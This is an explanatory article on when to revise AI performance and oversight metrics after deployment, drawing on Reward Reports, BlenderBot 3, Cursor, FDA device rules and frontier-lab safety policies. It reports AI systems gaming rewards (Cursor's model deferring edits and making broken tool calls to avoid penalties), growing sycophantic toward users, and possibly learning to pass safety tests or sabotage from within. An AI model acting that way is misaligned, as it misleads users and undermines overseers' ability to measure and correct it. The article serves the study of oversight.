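# Revising safety and performance metrics after a deployed AI system changes, and keeping oversight metrics separate from performance metrics

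## What performance and oversight metrics are, and how a deployed system changes

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) systems to the public judge them by metrics. A metric is a defined procedure that turns observations of a system into a number or a grade, such as the share of replies that users like or a score on a set of mathematics problems. Developers choose most of their metrics before release, then retrain the system, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. Users also ask it questions that nobody tried during testing. A metric that described the system well at launch can therefore describe it badly a year later, even if it is still calculated correctly.

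Developers and researchers disagree about when to revise a metric and which metrics should be used in training. Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from a 2022 proposal for documenting AI systems, which divides metrics into performance metrics and oversight metrics.

### A chatbot with two buttons

The developer of a public chatbot might put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every reply and use the share of each week's votes that are thumbs-up as a metric. A language model writes the replies, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

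The developer cares about whether the replies are true, useful and harmless, which can't be measured directly. The thumbs-up share is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for those qualities. Votes carry some information, but they are noisy and cover only a small share of messages. For example, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022 with these same two buttons. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of the larger of two versions liked 4.0% of its messages and disliked about 3%, so roughly 93% drew no vote. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, also judged messages from the smaller version, and they agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

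The votes were also mixed, so which version looks better depends on the measure the developer uses. The larger version got more likes than the smaller one (4.0% of messages against 3.41%) but also more complaints of rudeness (0.16% against 0.04%).

The votes only measure how users rate the chatbot until the developer uses them in training, when they start to change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process rates each one and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward signal, the score that training pushes a system to raise. OpenAI combines several such signals, and their relative weighting affects the model's final behaviour.

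The technique is reinforcement learning. In its standard formulation, the system takes an action at each step $t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total $\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$, where $H$ is the last step counted and $\gamma$, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) applies this formulation to a chatbot. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the text the model generates, the user's answer moves the conversation to its next state, and a thumbs-up can serve as $r_t$. Anything the designers leave out of $r_t$ has no direct effect on the weights, though it may rise or fall along with something they included.

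An update is any deliberate change to the deployed system. It can change the model's weights, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation (the system prompt), the filters on its output, the tools it can call or the routing that determines which model answers each request.

### Performance metrics and oversight metrics

Gilbert and colleagues define the two categories in their template for a Reward Report, a document that designers revise over the life of a system. Performance metrics are those "included explicitly in the reward signal". Designers should also list here any metric they use to tune the system, even if it never enters the reward. Oversight metrics are additional metrics that stay out of the reward signal but matter for supervising the system, such as a difference in performance between demographic groups. For each oversight metric, the designer has to explain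 why it is not part of the reward and why it still needs monitoring.

Whether a number is an oversight metric or a performance metric depends on how people use it, not on what it measures. The thumbs-up share is an oversight metric when the chatbot's developer reads it on a dashboard to check that nothing has gone wrong. It becomes a performance metric once the developer trains on it.

Under the rule about tuning, the thumbs-up share is also a performance metric if the developer uses it only to choose which version of the chatbot to release. Suppose the developer never trains on votes, but each month builds ten candidate versions, shows each to a small group of users and releases the one with the best votes. Over time, the chatbot will move towards whatever earns votes, much as it would under training, but more slowly.

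OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users as both an oversight metric and a performance metric. It runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version before general release, and considers their votes when deciding whether to release it. In April 2025 it also added votes to the reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. A safety metric is not necessarily an oversight metric either. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether answers are safe when it designs its reward signals, so a safety score used in this way is a performance metric.

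Sorting a real system's metrics is harder than the definitions suggest. For BlenderBot 3, Gilbert and colleagues classify the votes as performance metrics, along with the output of classifiers (small programs that label a message as safe or unsafe, a topic as sensitive or a user as hostile). They classify the percentage of messages with unsafe topics as an oversight metric, along with users' ratings and comments. But they also describe the system's reward as based on minimising safety risk. If the same classifier supplies both the reward and this percentage, the percentage is hardly a separate check, and by their definition it belongs with the performance metrics.

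An oversight metric can also become a performance metric when it reveals a problem and the designers use it to correct the system. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The team noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Until then, the edit rate could be considered an oversight metric. Under a strict reading of the definition, it would count as a performance metric once the designers had used it to tune the system.

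### How the chatbot changes after release

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback between a system and its surroundings: control, behaviour and exogenous. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, uses a household thermostat to explain them.

Control feedback is the system's reaction to its current input under a rule that stays the same. The thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold. The chatbot's reply also depends on the conversation so far, so a user who writes angrily or has been talking for three hours may see behaviour that short, polite test questions never produced. BlenderBot 3 also searched the internet and kept a memory of earlier messages, so its answer to a question could differ between Monday and Friday even with identical weights. Some variation has no outside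 cause. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that AI systems typically give a range of outputs for the same input, and that a small change in a metric may reflect only this variation.

With behaviour feedback, experience changes the rule itself. A "smart" thermostat studies past temperatures and heats more aggressively in winter. The chatbot's developer collects votes and retrains the model. Meta did this with BlenderBot 3. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports experiments using conversations and votes from the public site between 5 August and 17 November 2022, a loop that took months. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues can turn user reactions into new weights, run them through the company's test suites and release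 them about every five hours. If the team reviewed a metric once a week, it might cover dozens of model versions.

Retraining is only one route. Gilbert and colleagues count better prompts as behaviour feedback too, and changes outside the weights can be large enough for users to notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in the spring of 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to three changes in the product around the model:

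- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because some users had complained of long waits. Other users then found the assistant less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
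- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of the model's messages. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and the instruction came out on 20 April.

All three changes were updates in the sense used here, though one did something its makers had not intended. Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Several weeks of testing the length instruction had shown no loss, and engineers found the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations. A developer who reviewed metrics only after retraining would not have reviewed them after any of these changes.

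Exogenous feedback occurs when the world outside a system changes in response to it. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news recommender optimized for clicks, which leads editors to write more sensational headlines. For a chatbot, the most likely change is in what people ask. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before. According to Gizmodo's report on an OpenAI study, the share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

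Such a shift can change a metric by itself. Suppose that users vote equally often on every subject, and that they approve of 80% of the replies they vote on about work and 60% of the rest (these approval rates are invented). With the June 2024 mix of subjects, the overall thumbs-up share is 0.47 × 80% + 0.53 × 60%, or about 69%. With the mix of a year later, it is 0.27 × 80% + 0.73 × 60%, or about 65%. The metric drops four points even though the chatbot answers each kind of question as well as before.

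Use of a chatbot can change because individual users change their habits or because the mix of users changes. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues asked how to document the first kind of change, in which using these systems alters people's behaviour. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found little of it. Users as a group changed over the study period, often towards the habits of the most active users, but individuals barely changed, and those who would become heavy users behaved differently from the start. A changing mix of users is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for Copilot. A developer who wants to know why the thumbs-up share has moved would need to follow the same users over time, because the weekly total cannot show which kind of change caused it.

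Drift is the wider term for change over time in a system's behaviour, or in the users and conditions it meets, whether or not anyone updated the system. Exogenous feedback is the part of drift that the system itself helped to cause. Other drift has outside causes, and a developer often cannot tell which kind is occurring. Newer usage figures from OpenAI show people over 35 sending a growing share of ChatGPT messages in nearly every country, with rises of more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. Either the product or their employers may have drawn them in, but in both cases this year's votes come from a different mix of users than last year's.

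### Goodhart's law and the two disputes

Drift causes problems even when nobody acts on a metric. Goodhart's law describes a further problem, which is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The thumbs-up share tracks the quality of replies fairly well while nobody is trying to raise it, but once people try, it can rise for reasons unrelated to quality. The law doesn't specify how quickly this happens, so a metric may stay reliable for a long time under mild pressure. Performance metrics are under this pressure by definition. Oversight metrics avoid the direct form of it as long as nobody trains, tunes or selects on them.

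One dispute is over whether a metric should change when the system does. If the chatbot's users switch from asking about spreadsheets to asking about their marriages, the share of thumbs-up ratings no longer measures what it used to, and the natural response is to revise it. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that static thresholds cannot capture how a learning system performs in the real world. The opposing worry is that a developer who changes the metric along with the system can no longer compare the new version with the old, and may settle, without any bad intent, on whichever measure makes the latest release look best. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants asked for performance baselines and for thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review, both of which require a metric that stays the same.

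The other dispute is about whether to keep oversight metrics separate from performance metrics. If the chatbot's developer has a decent measure of harmful replies, keeping it out of the reward protects it as a check on what training has done. Gilbert and colleagues want documentation to include rich measurements of behaviour that the reward leaves out. But a developer who can measure harm and declines to train against it may release a more harmful chatbot than necessary, which is hard to justify for the sake of a clean measurement. An obvious compromise is to train on one measure of harm and hold back another. This works only if the second measure can catch what the first one misses, and if the developer resists tuning the system every time the second measure gives a poor result.

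## The case for revising metrics after every update

Gilbert and colleagues argue that the common practice of setting a pass mark before release, and treating any AI system that clears it as fit for its job from then on, fails for systems that learn from their users or alter the conditions they work in. Such a system can keep clearing the mark while its effects change. Their white paper gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive very defensively. The car itself may be safe, but it could still disrupt traffic at intersections. A safety test of the car alone would miss this, and its designers could hardly list every such effect in advance.

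Gilbert and colleagues conclude that designers should keep rewriting a system's documentation for as long as the system runs. Their most specific instruction about metrics is in their example report on BlenderBot 3. Whenever designers add an entry to the changelog, they should re-evaluate their metrics and change the definitions and categories to match, including which metrics count as oversight and which as performance. Every update therefore calls for a review, though the review may leave every metric unchanged. A metric crossing a set threshold can also prompt a review, but Gilbert and colleagues object to relying on a fixed threshold as proof that the system works.

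### What a Reward Report records about metrics

A Reward Report has six sections, and eight of the headings within them concern metrics. The table shows each of these headings with an entry from an example by Gilbert and colleagues about a traffic controller at a freeway exit in California. The controller comes from real research, but Gilbert and colleagues invented its deployment. The controller advises self-driving cars on lanes and acceleration, and the cars then steady the traffic around them and break up stop-and-go waves.

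| Heading | What designers write there | Entry for the traffic controller |
|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | Metrics in the reward or used for tuning, and why they chose them | Overall speed, gaps between vehicles, absence of collisions |
| Oversight metrics | Metrics outside the reward, and why they still need watching | Vehicles leaving per hour, congestion, time spent on the stretch |
| Known failure modes | Past cases of reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) or other misbehaviour | The 500-metre stretch in the simulation was too short for realistic traffic to form |
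| Measurement details | How they measure each quantity, whether the method stays consistent and when it is valid | Cameras, radar and laser sensors, which bad weather can block |
| Evaluation validity | How far tests before release support conclusions about the deployed system | Driving learned on a simulated ring road carried over to a simulated open road |
| Reporting cadence | How often they revisit the report | About every six weeks |
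| Update triggers | Events that force an earlier review | Collisions, near misses, a new type of vehicle, a new law |
| Changelog | What changed, when and why | Six entries from October 2020 to June 2021 |

The changelog of this invented deployment shows how a system can meet its targets and still cause trouble. The controller's reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = 25 - |25 - s_t| - 0.1 \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - g_{i,t})$$

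where 25 metres per second is the desired speed, $s_t$ is the actual speed of traffic, and $g_{i,t}$ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. Gaps shorter than one second incur a penalty, which the factor of 0.1 scales down. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two self-driving cars follow at half a second, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5), or 19.9. Nothing in the formula depends on the type of vehicle or on the streets beyond the exit.

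In April 2021, officials notice that the controller holds back diesel vehicles near the exit. They add diesel traffic and congestion to the oversight metrics but leave the reward unchanged, because accidents and complaints have not risen. In May, the new metrics show a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit, and the officials change nothing. In June, they call an emergency meeting because residents of a nearby city are complaining about diesel vehicles on their streets. They consult the changelog and work out why the vehicles are there. The controller still meets its thresholds for the key performance metrics.

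The original metrics would never have revealed the problem, and the metrics added in April helped explain it. But nobody had set a level of diesel traffic at which the officials had to act, so residents had to complain to force a review. A new oversight metric needs an update trigger, an event or threshold set in advance that requires designers to conduct a review.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota have run MovieLens, a film recommendation site, since 1997. According to their report, the site began in 2003 to accept half stars as well as whole ones, the change users had requested most in a survey. In 2014 it removed a legend explaining what each number of stars meant. The designers could check whether this had altered the ratings, and broad trends stayed the same.

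The 2014 version also changed how the site ranked films. Previously, the site used only the rating it predicted a user would give. The new version combined each film's standing on predicted rating (weighted 0.9) with its standing on recent popularity (weighted 0.1), both on a scale from 0 to 1. A film with 0.90 for predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity would score 0.83, below a film with 0.85 and 0.90, which would score 0.855. Predicted ratings alone therefore no longer determined which films users saw first. The researchers had judged their models mainly on accuracy, but from this version on they also measured popularity and the diversity of recommendations.

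Some systems' metrics need little revision. In a report on MuZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and video games, Gilbert and colleagues anticipate no updates while the system plays closed games. The rules of chess don't change in response to the player, so a test game is the same task as a real one.

### Why a new model card for each version may not be enough

Developers usually document AI models with model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A card describes a finished model, including its recommended uses, scores on core metrics and known ethical problems. A face detection model can have the same card in many products. A Reward Report covers only one deployment, because the same model may receive different feedback elsewhere. Designers begin the report before release and continue it afterwards.

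Developers could instead issue a new model card with each version. Gilbert and colleagues object that a card leaves out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would challenge those expectations. They add that successive updates can undo earlier work to reduce harm, and that outsiders often use a model through an interface that stays the same when the model changes.

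Only one of the objections, that model cards don't give reasons for changing a metric, applies to the format itself. A conscientious developer could publish a card for every version behind an interface, and readers could compare the measures of harm on each. But if a metric changed between cards, readers couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the metric or hidden a bad score.

In practice, developers may never write the later cards. Lambert's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, written for a course run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, describes model cards as documents that developers fill out when they create a model and then don't update as the model becomes part of a changing system.

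### What the BlenderBot 3 report contains and leaves blank

Gilbert and colleagues based their main example, BlenderBot 3, on Meta's public documents and correspondence with the chatbot's designers. Besides the votes and the safety classifiers, the performance metrics they list include the complaints users can select after a thumbs-down (spam, off topic, rude, nonsensical or another reason). Under oversight metrics, they suggest that harmful publicity might also prompt an intervention.

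Measures of safety appear under both headings, as classifiers and as the percentage of messages with unsafe topics, and in the description of the reward, which uses an off-the-shelf detector. They also appear under two others:

- Known failure modes include a filter that marks the user's message and the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. If the result is unsafe, the chatbot gives a canned response.

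- Performance standards include a test that runs a safety classifier on the chatbot's messages and another that checks how it responds to offensive content.

If one classifier does several of these jobs, its blind spots affect all of them. For example, if it misses politely worded insults, the reward will not discourage them, the filter will let them through, and the oversight percentage will not count them. Whether this happens depends on which classifier supplies each number. Designers would explain that under the "measurement details" heading, but it is blank.

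The much fuller entry on evaluation validity notes that users may vote only on exceptionally good or bad replies, so the chatbot could be far more inappropriate or unhelpful than the votes suggest. The complaint menu has no specific option for a reply that is accurate and polite but off-putting. Crowdworkers' test conversations lasted only 15 messages, and crowdworkers were less inclined than users to call a reply rude. A later version could make any of these problems better or worse, so designers can use the entry as a checklist.

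Meta had not said how often it would retrain the model, and as of January 2023 its team had named no event that would trigger a review. Gilbert and colleagues guess that a review might follow a public controversy on the scale of the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into repeating offensive text. They could not find out how Meta would weigh users' data against the paid labels from the initial training, or how it would update its detection of hostile users as those users adapted. The report's changelog records no updates.

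### A review to run after an update

The instruction to re-evaluate metrics does not include steps. The procedure below is a synthesis that builds on the template's questions, and it is untested.

A metric describes a system only if four assumptions hold. The observations must resemble real use. The instrument, whether a button, a classifier or a panel of raters, must score them as it did before the update. People must use the number in the way its category implies, and the quality it stands for must still matter. An update can break any of these assumptions without changing how the metric is calculated.

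1. List every update since the last review and any known change in the users. Write down the expected effects before looking at results.
2. State the assumptions behind each metric. Many should already be in the report under measurement details and evaluation validity.
3. Mark each metric with an assumption that the change could break. The others need no further work.
4. Check the marked assumptions, for instance by comparing the metric with fresh human judgements of a sample of conversations.
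5. Decide what to do with each marked metric. Keep it if its assumptions hold. Redefine it if the quality still matters but the measurement no longer captures it. Retire it if the quality has stopped mattering or nobody can measure it any more. Reclassify it if people now use the number differently. Add a metric if the update has created a way to fail that none of the existing ones covers.
6. Record the old and new definitions, the reason for the change, the last score under the old definition and the first under the new one, and the event that will trigger the next review.
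7. At the next review, compare the expected effects with what happened.

The first and last steps follow Gilbert and colleagues' advice in the BlenderBot 3 changelog that designers record their expectations before a scheduled change so they can check them later. A wrong forecast suggests that the designers misunderstand the system, even if every metric looks good.

### A chatbot that gains a memory

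Suppose the developer of a public chatbot adds long-term memory. Software extracts facts about users from their conversations, stores them and supplies them to the model in later conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that the weights stay the same because the model is only looking up information.

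Research on memory suggests that the update still calls for a review. Developers mostly use one short conversation to test for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems on synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. Models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that received the earlier chat history, and the step that extracts memories made the problem substantially worse. A developer who tested the new feature by pasting old conversations into the model would therefore underestimate its effect.

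*PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 queries, with and without stored memories. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy, though the models still failed about 30% of the time on average. The AI judge was given the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some answers as sycophantic because they matched a belief the model had not been given. Since the queries and the judge were the same in both conditions, memory is the likely cause of the difference.

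The table applies the review to an invented set of metrics for this chatbot.

| Metric | Assumption to check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed set of mathematics problems | Stored memories play no part, since test accounts have none | Keep, with a note that it describes the chatbot without memories |
| Thumbs-up share, used in training | The model knows only what the user has said in this conversation | Redefine, with separate figures for users with memory on and off |
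| Sycophancy in short conversations, used for oversight | One conversation contains everything that might sway the model | Keep, and add a test that asks the same questions with and without stored beliefs |
| Share of questions that get the same answer from two accounts | Different answers are a fault | Retire, because memory is meant to tailor answers |
| Share of users who return within a week, used for oversight | Nobody tunes the system on it | Reclassify as a performance metric, because the team used it to decide how much to store |
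| Replies that mention a stored personal detail where it doesn't belong | No existing metric covers this | Add as an oversight metric |

The decision on sycophancy matters most here. Suppose the old test gives 8% both before and after the update, while the new one gives 21% with stored beliefs and 9% without them. A developer with only the old test would conclude that memory had done no harm. The changelog should give all four figures and warn readers that the difference between 8% and 21% is not a trend, because the scores come from different tests.

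### The cost of so many reviews

Reviewing metrics after every update takes a lot of time if updates are frequent. If a system has 20 metrics and each takes ten minutes to review, a developer who updates once a month will spend 40 hours a year on reviews. Cursor can produce a new version of its coding model every five hours. At that pace, the developer would have to do about 1,750 reviews a year, which would take more than 5,800 hours, or full-time work for about three people. The reviewers would probably soon start approving metrics without much thought.

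The procedure reduces this burden by sending most metrics straight through at the third step. A routine retraining on another few hours of data may affect very few assumptions, while a new memory feature affects many. Designers can also schedule updates around the reviews. In the freeway example, officials meet about every six weeks and the controller is retrained after each meeting, so every new version has a review. A company racing to improve its product may not accept that delay.

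Automation can help with some of the documentation. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) proposes software that regularly compares a standard documentation template with current practice in published model cards, which would reduce the need for frequent workshops. The software can also score a developer's documentation against the template. This would help keep the template's headings up to date, but someone still has to work out whether a thumbs-up means the same thing after an update.

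### How many Reward Reports exist

There is little evidence that developers will maintain such documents. The 2023 version of the paper by Gilbert and colleagues contains four completed reports, but none is a record that a developer kept while running a system. The freeway deployment is fictional, the MovieLens changelog is reconstructed from a published history, the MuZero report looks back over a series of finished programs, and the BlenderBot 3 report has no updates to record. The project's website links to a template and invites contributions but lists no finished reports, and its team page still describes a job in the summer of 2021 as upcoming.

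BlenderBot 3 changed after the published report. In June 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* described BlenderBot 3x, a version Meta had fine-tuned on data from the public site. Human evaluators rated it above the original, though problems remained. The paper also warns that as models overtake average human performance, people find it harder to evaluate them and give useful feedback. A changelog entry for the new version would have been the place to reconsider what users' votes could still measure.

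One explanation for the low uptake, from Hugging Face's course, is that many of the most influential systems belong to lightly regulated private companies, leaving the public to document them. Outsiders can describe buttons and published tests, but they can't describe measurement details that a company keeps private.

Because few developers have adopted the template, there is little evidence on whether a regularly updated report catches problems that a fixed set of metrics would miss. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of research on AI documentation, found that most empirical studies looked at documentation at a single point in time. Such studies offer little insight into whether repeated revision improves documentation. Low uptake doesn't refute the argument for revising metrics, though, and developers sometimes revise them without the template. The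 MovieLens researchers changed their evaluations along with their ranking, and Cursor rewrote a reward after noticing a fall in the rate of edits.

### Systems that learn while people use them

Metrics can be reviewed after an update only if the update has an end. *BlenderBot 3* describes continual learning as its aim, but it sets out a plan to train in successive large batches, which leaves a clear before and after. Cursor's five-hour cycle also produces separate versions, but problems can arise long before the next scheduled review. According to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the model learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards.

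A system that learns continually in the stricter sense changes its weights during use, so it may have no separate versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that this had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models. The initiative illustrates the danger with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons, and it gradually learns to refuse less. The original test of refusals then no longer describes the assistant, even though nobody attacked it or decided to update it. Constant testing might not solve this, because the assistant could learn from the tests and become good at passing them.

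Since there is no version boundary, the group suggests using a drift bound, a limit on how far the system may move from its evaluated state before a new evaluation starts automatically. Developers would also log what the system learned, and might separate the parts responsible for safety from the parts that learn. None of these ideas is fully developed, but a drift bound fits the case for revising metrics because it provides a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone announcing an update.

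Gradual decline can go unnoticed if a developer compares each result only with the previous one. Suppose that an assistant refuses 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests in its first evaluation, and that a fall of more than two percentage points triggers a review. If the developer compares each month with the month before, a steady loss of one point a month will never trigger a review, and after a year the assistant will refuse only 86%. Comparing each month with the original evaluation would trigger a review in the third month, but only if the requests and the scoring method stay the same.

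## The case for fixing metrics in advance

One reason to keep a metric fixed is to detect gradual declines, such as the fall in the assistant's refusal rate. A developer who rewrites the test every few months will miss such a decline because they can't distinguish it from the effects of changing the test.

Stable metrics also limit what a developer can do with a bad result. Suppose a company sets up a launch gate in January that blocks the release of any version of its chatbot that gives harmful replies to more than 2% of 1,000 test prompts. In June a new version gives 26 harmful replies, or 2.6%. The team rereads them, decides that nine shouldn't count because they answered requests for crime fiction, and releases the version with a score of 1.7%.

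All nine decisions may be right, but nobody reread the 974 replies that passed, some of which might have looked harmful on a second reading. Nobody would have reread anything if the first count had been 18. Because the team looks for mistakes only after a failure, its corrections can only help the new version. Honest people can loosen a standard this way without noticing. The team can prevent this by settling the definition of harm before anyone sees the results. It could still exclude crime fiction from the next test.

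A fixed rule also lets outsiders check whether a company has followed it. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. After the company announced its model Claude Mythos, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argued that version 3.0 of the policy required it to publish, within 30 days of some internal deployments, a discussion of how the model affected its earlier risk analysis, and that it had not done so. Whether or not this reading is correct, outsiders could compare the company's conduct with a specific deadline, which they could not have done with a promise to assess risks "as appropriate".

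### How the FDA lets AI medical devices change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that lets a device change while the tests stay fixed. Many updates to AI devices used to require a new marketing submission, the application a manufacturer makes to sell a device. A manufacturer can now include a predetermined change control plan in its submission. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

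The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, set out the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. The methods cover data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The manufacturer sets its tests and acceptance criteria in the performance evaluation part.

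A hypothetical manufacturer sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans of adults. It expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner and plans to retrain the software on images from that scanner. Its plan specifies where the images will come from, which ones it will hold back for testing, and which parts of the software retraining may change. A retrained version must flag at least 93% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy scans, on both old and new scanners. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer considers the risk that learning the new scanner will make the software worse on the old one. The table shows how the plan would apply to several proposals.

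| Proposal | Covered by the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release a retrained version that flags 95% of bleeds and 8% of healthy scans on both scanners | Yes | The manufacturer can release it without a new submission |
| Release a retrained version that flags 91% of bleeds | No, because it fails a test in the plan | The manufacturer keeps the current version and may try again |
| Lower the pass mark to 90% | No, because the FDA authorized 93% | The manufacturer has to go back to the FDA |
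| Flag tumours as well as bleeds | No, because this is a new medical purpose | The manufacturer has to go back to the FDA |
| Use the software on children | No, because the plan and its tests cover adults | The manufacturer has to go back to the FDA |

The third row matters most for the dispute over metrics. The manufacturer can argue for a lower pass mark, and may have good reasons, but it has to persuade a regulator that has no stake in launching the product. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission, with a flowchart for deciding. The guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but a manufacturer that wants to skip repeated submissions still needs the FDA to accept its plan.

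The FDA's approach suits changes that a developer can foresee and qualities that it can verify, so a chatbot would be harder to fit into such a plan. Doctors can establish whether a scan shows a bleed, so the 93% has a clear meaning before and after retraining. The manufacturer also knows roughly what it will want to change. A chatbot's developer could declare that it will retrain the model every month, but it could hardly have foreseen that users would start asking for marriage advice. A fixed test also wouldn't have helped with the chatbot that gained a memory, because its old sycophancy test gave the same score before and after the update.

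### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly write their own safety rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, includes a security standard that specifies which kinds of attackers the company must be able to prevent from stealing a model's weights.

The standard had excluded one group of employees, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to the model.

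In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explained the decision in terms of the two dangers that ASL-3 addressed. One was that a model might help many people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, than by stealing the model's weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. The other danger was that a model capable of AI research might sabotage the company from within, which usually wouldn't require stealing the weights. On its website, Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

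The next day Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, accused the company in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* of having "quietly weakened" its requirements just in time to meet them. He welcomed the new protections but doubted that the change was small. By his reading, ASL-3 no longer required protection against theft by any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic hadn't explained which systems those were, and outsiders didn't know how many employees could access them.

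The disagreement depends largely on how many people have such access. Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing if the number is 20, but if it includes most of the company's engineers, the exclusion removes much of the protection against insiders. The timing is suspicious but doesn't show that the company would have failed the old standard. Anthropic also said that it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution, before it was sure that the model needed it. It didn't say in the changelog whether its defences met the earlier wording, which would have been the most useful thing to know.

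### Why Anthropic gave up tests fixed in advance

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, to be run every three months. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability. It said predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

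At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months and admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests, though a cynic could say it extended the deadline because it had missed it. Anthropic's account is direct evidence that fixed tests have a drawback, but it comes from the company the tests were meant to restrain. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback too, since different parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

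In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that capabilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels. When Claude Opus 4 came out two months later, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for releasing the model without meeting requirements it had promised to meet.

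### Changing what happens when a model crosses a threshold

A developer can keep a risk threshold fixed but change what it must do when a model crosses that threshold. Fortune (2025) reported such a change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

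In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused some training. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the critical threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards.

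Anthropic's recent history is similar. Its old policy committed it to pause development if it lacked the required safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company turned its most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

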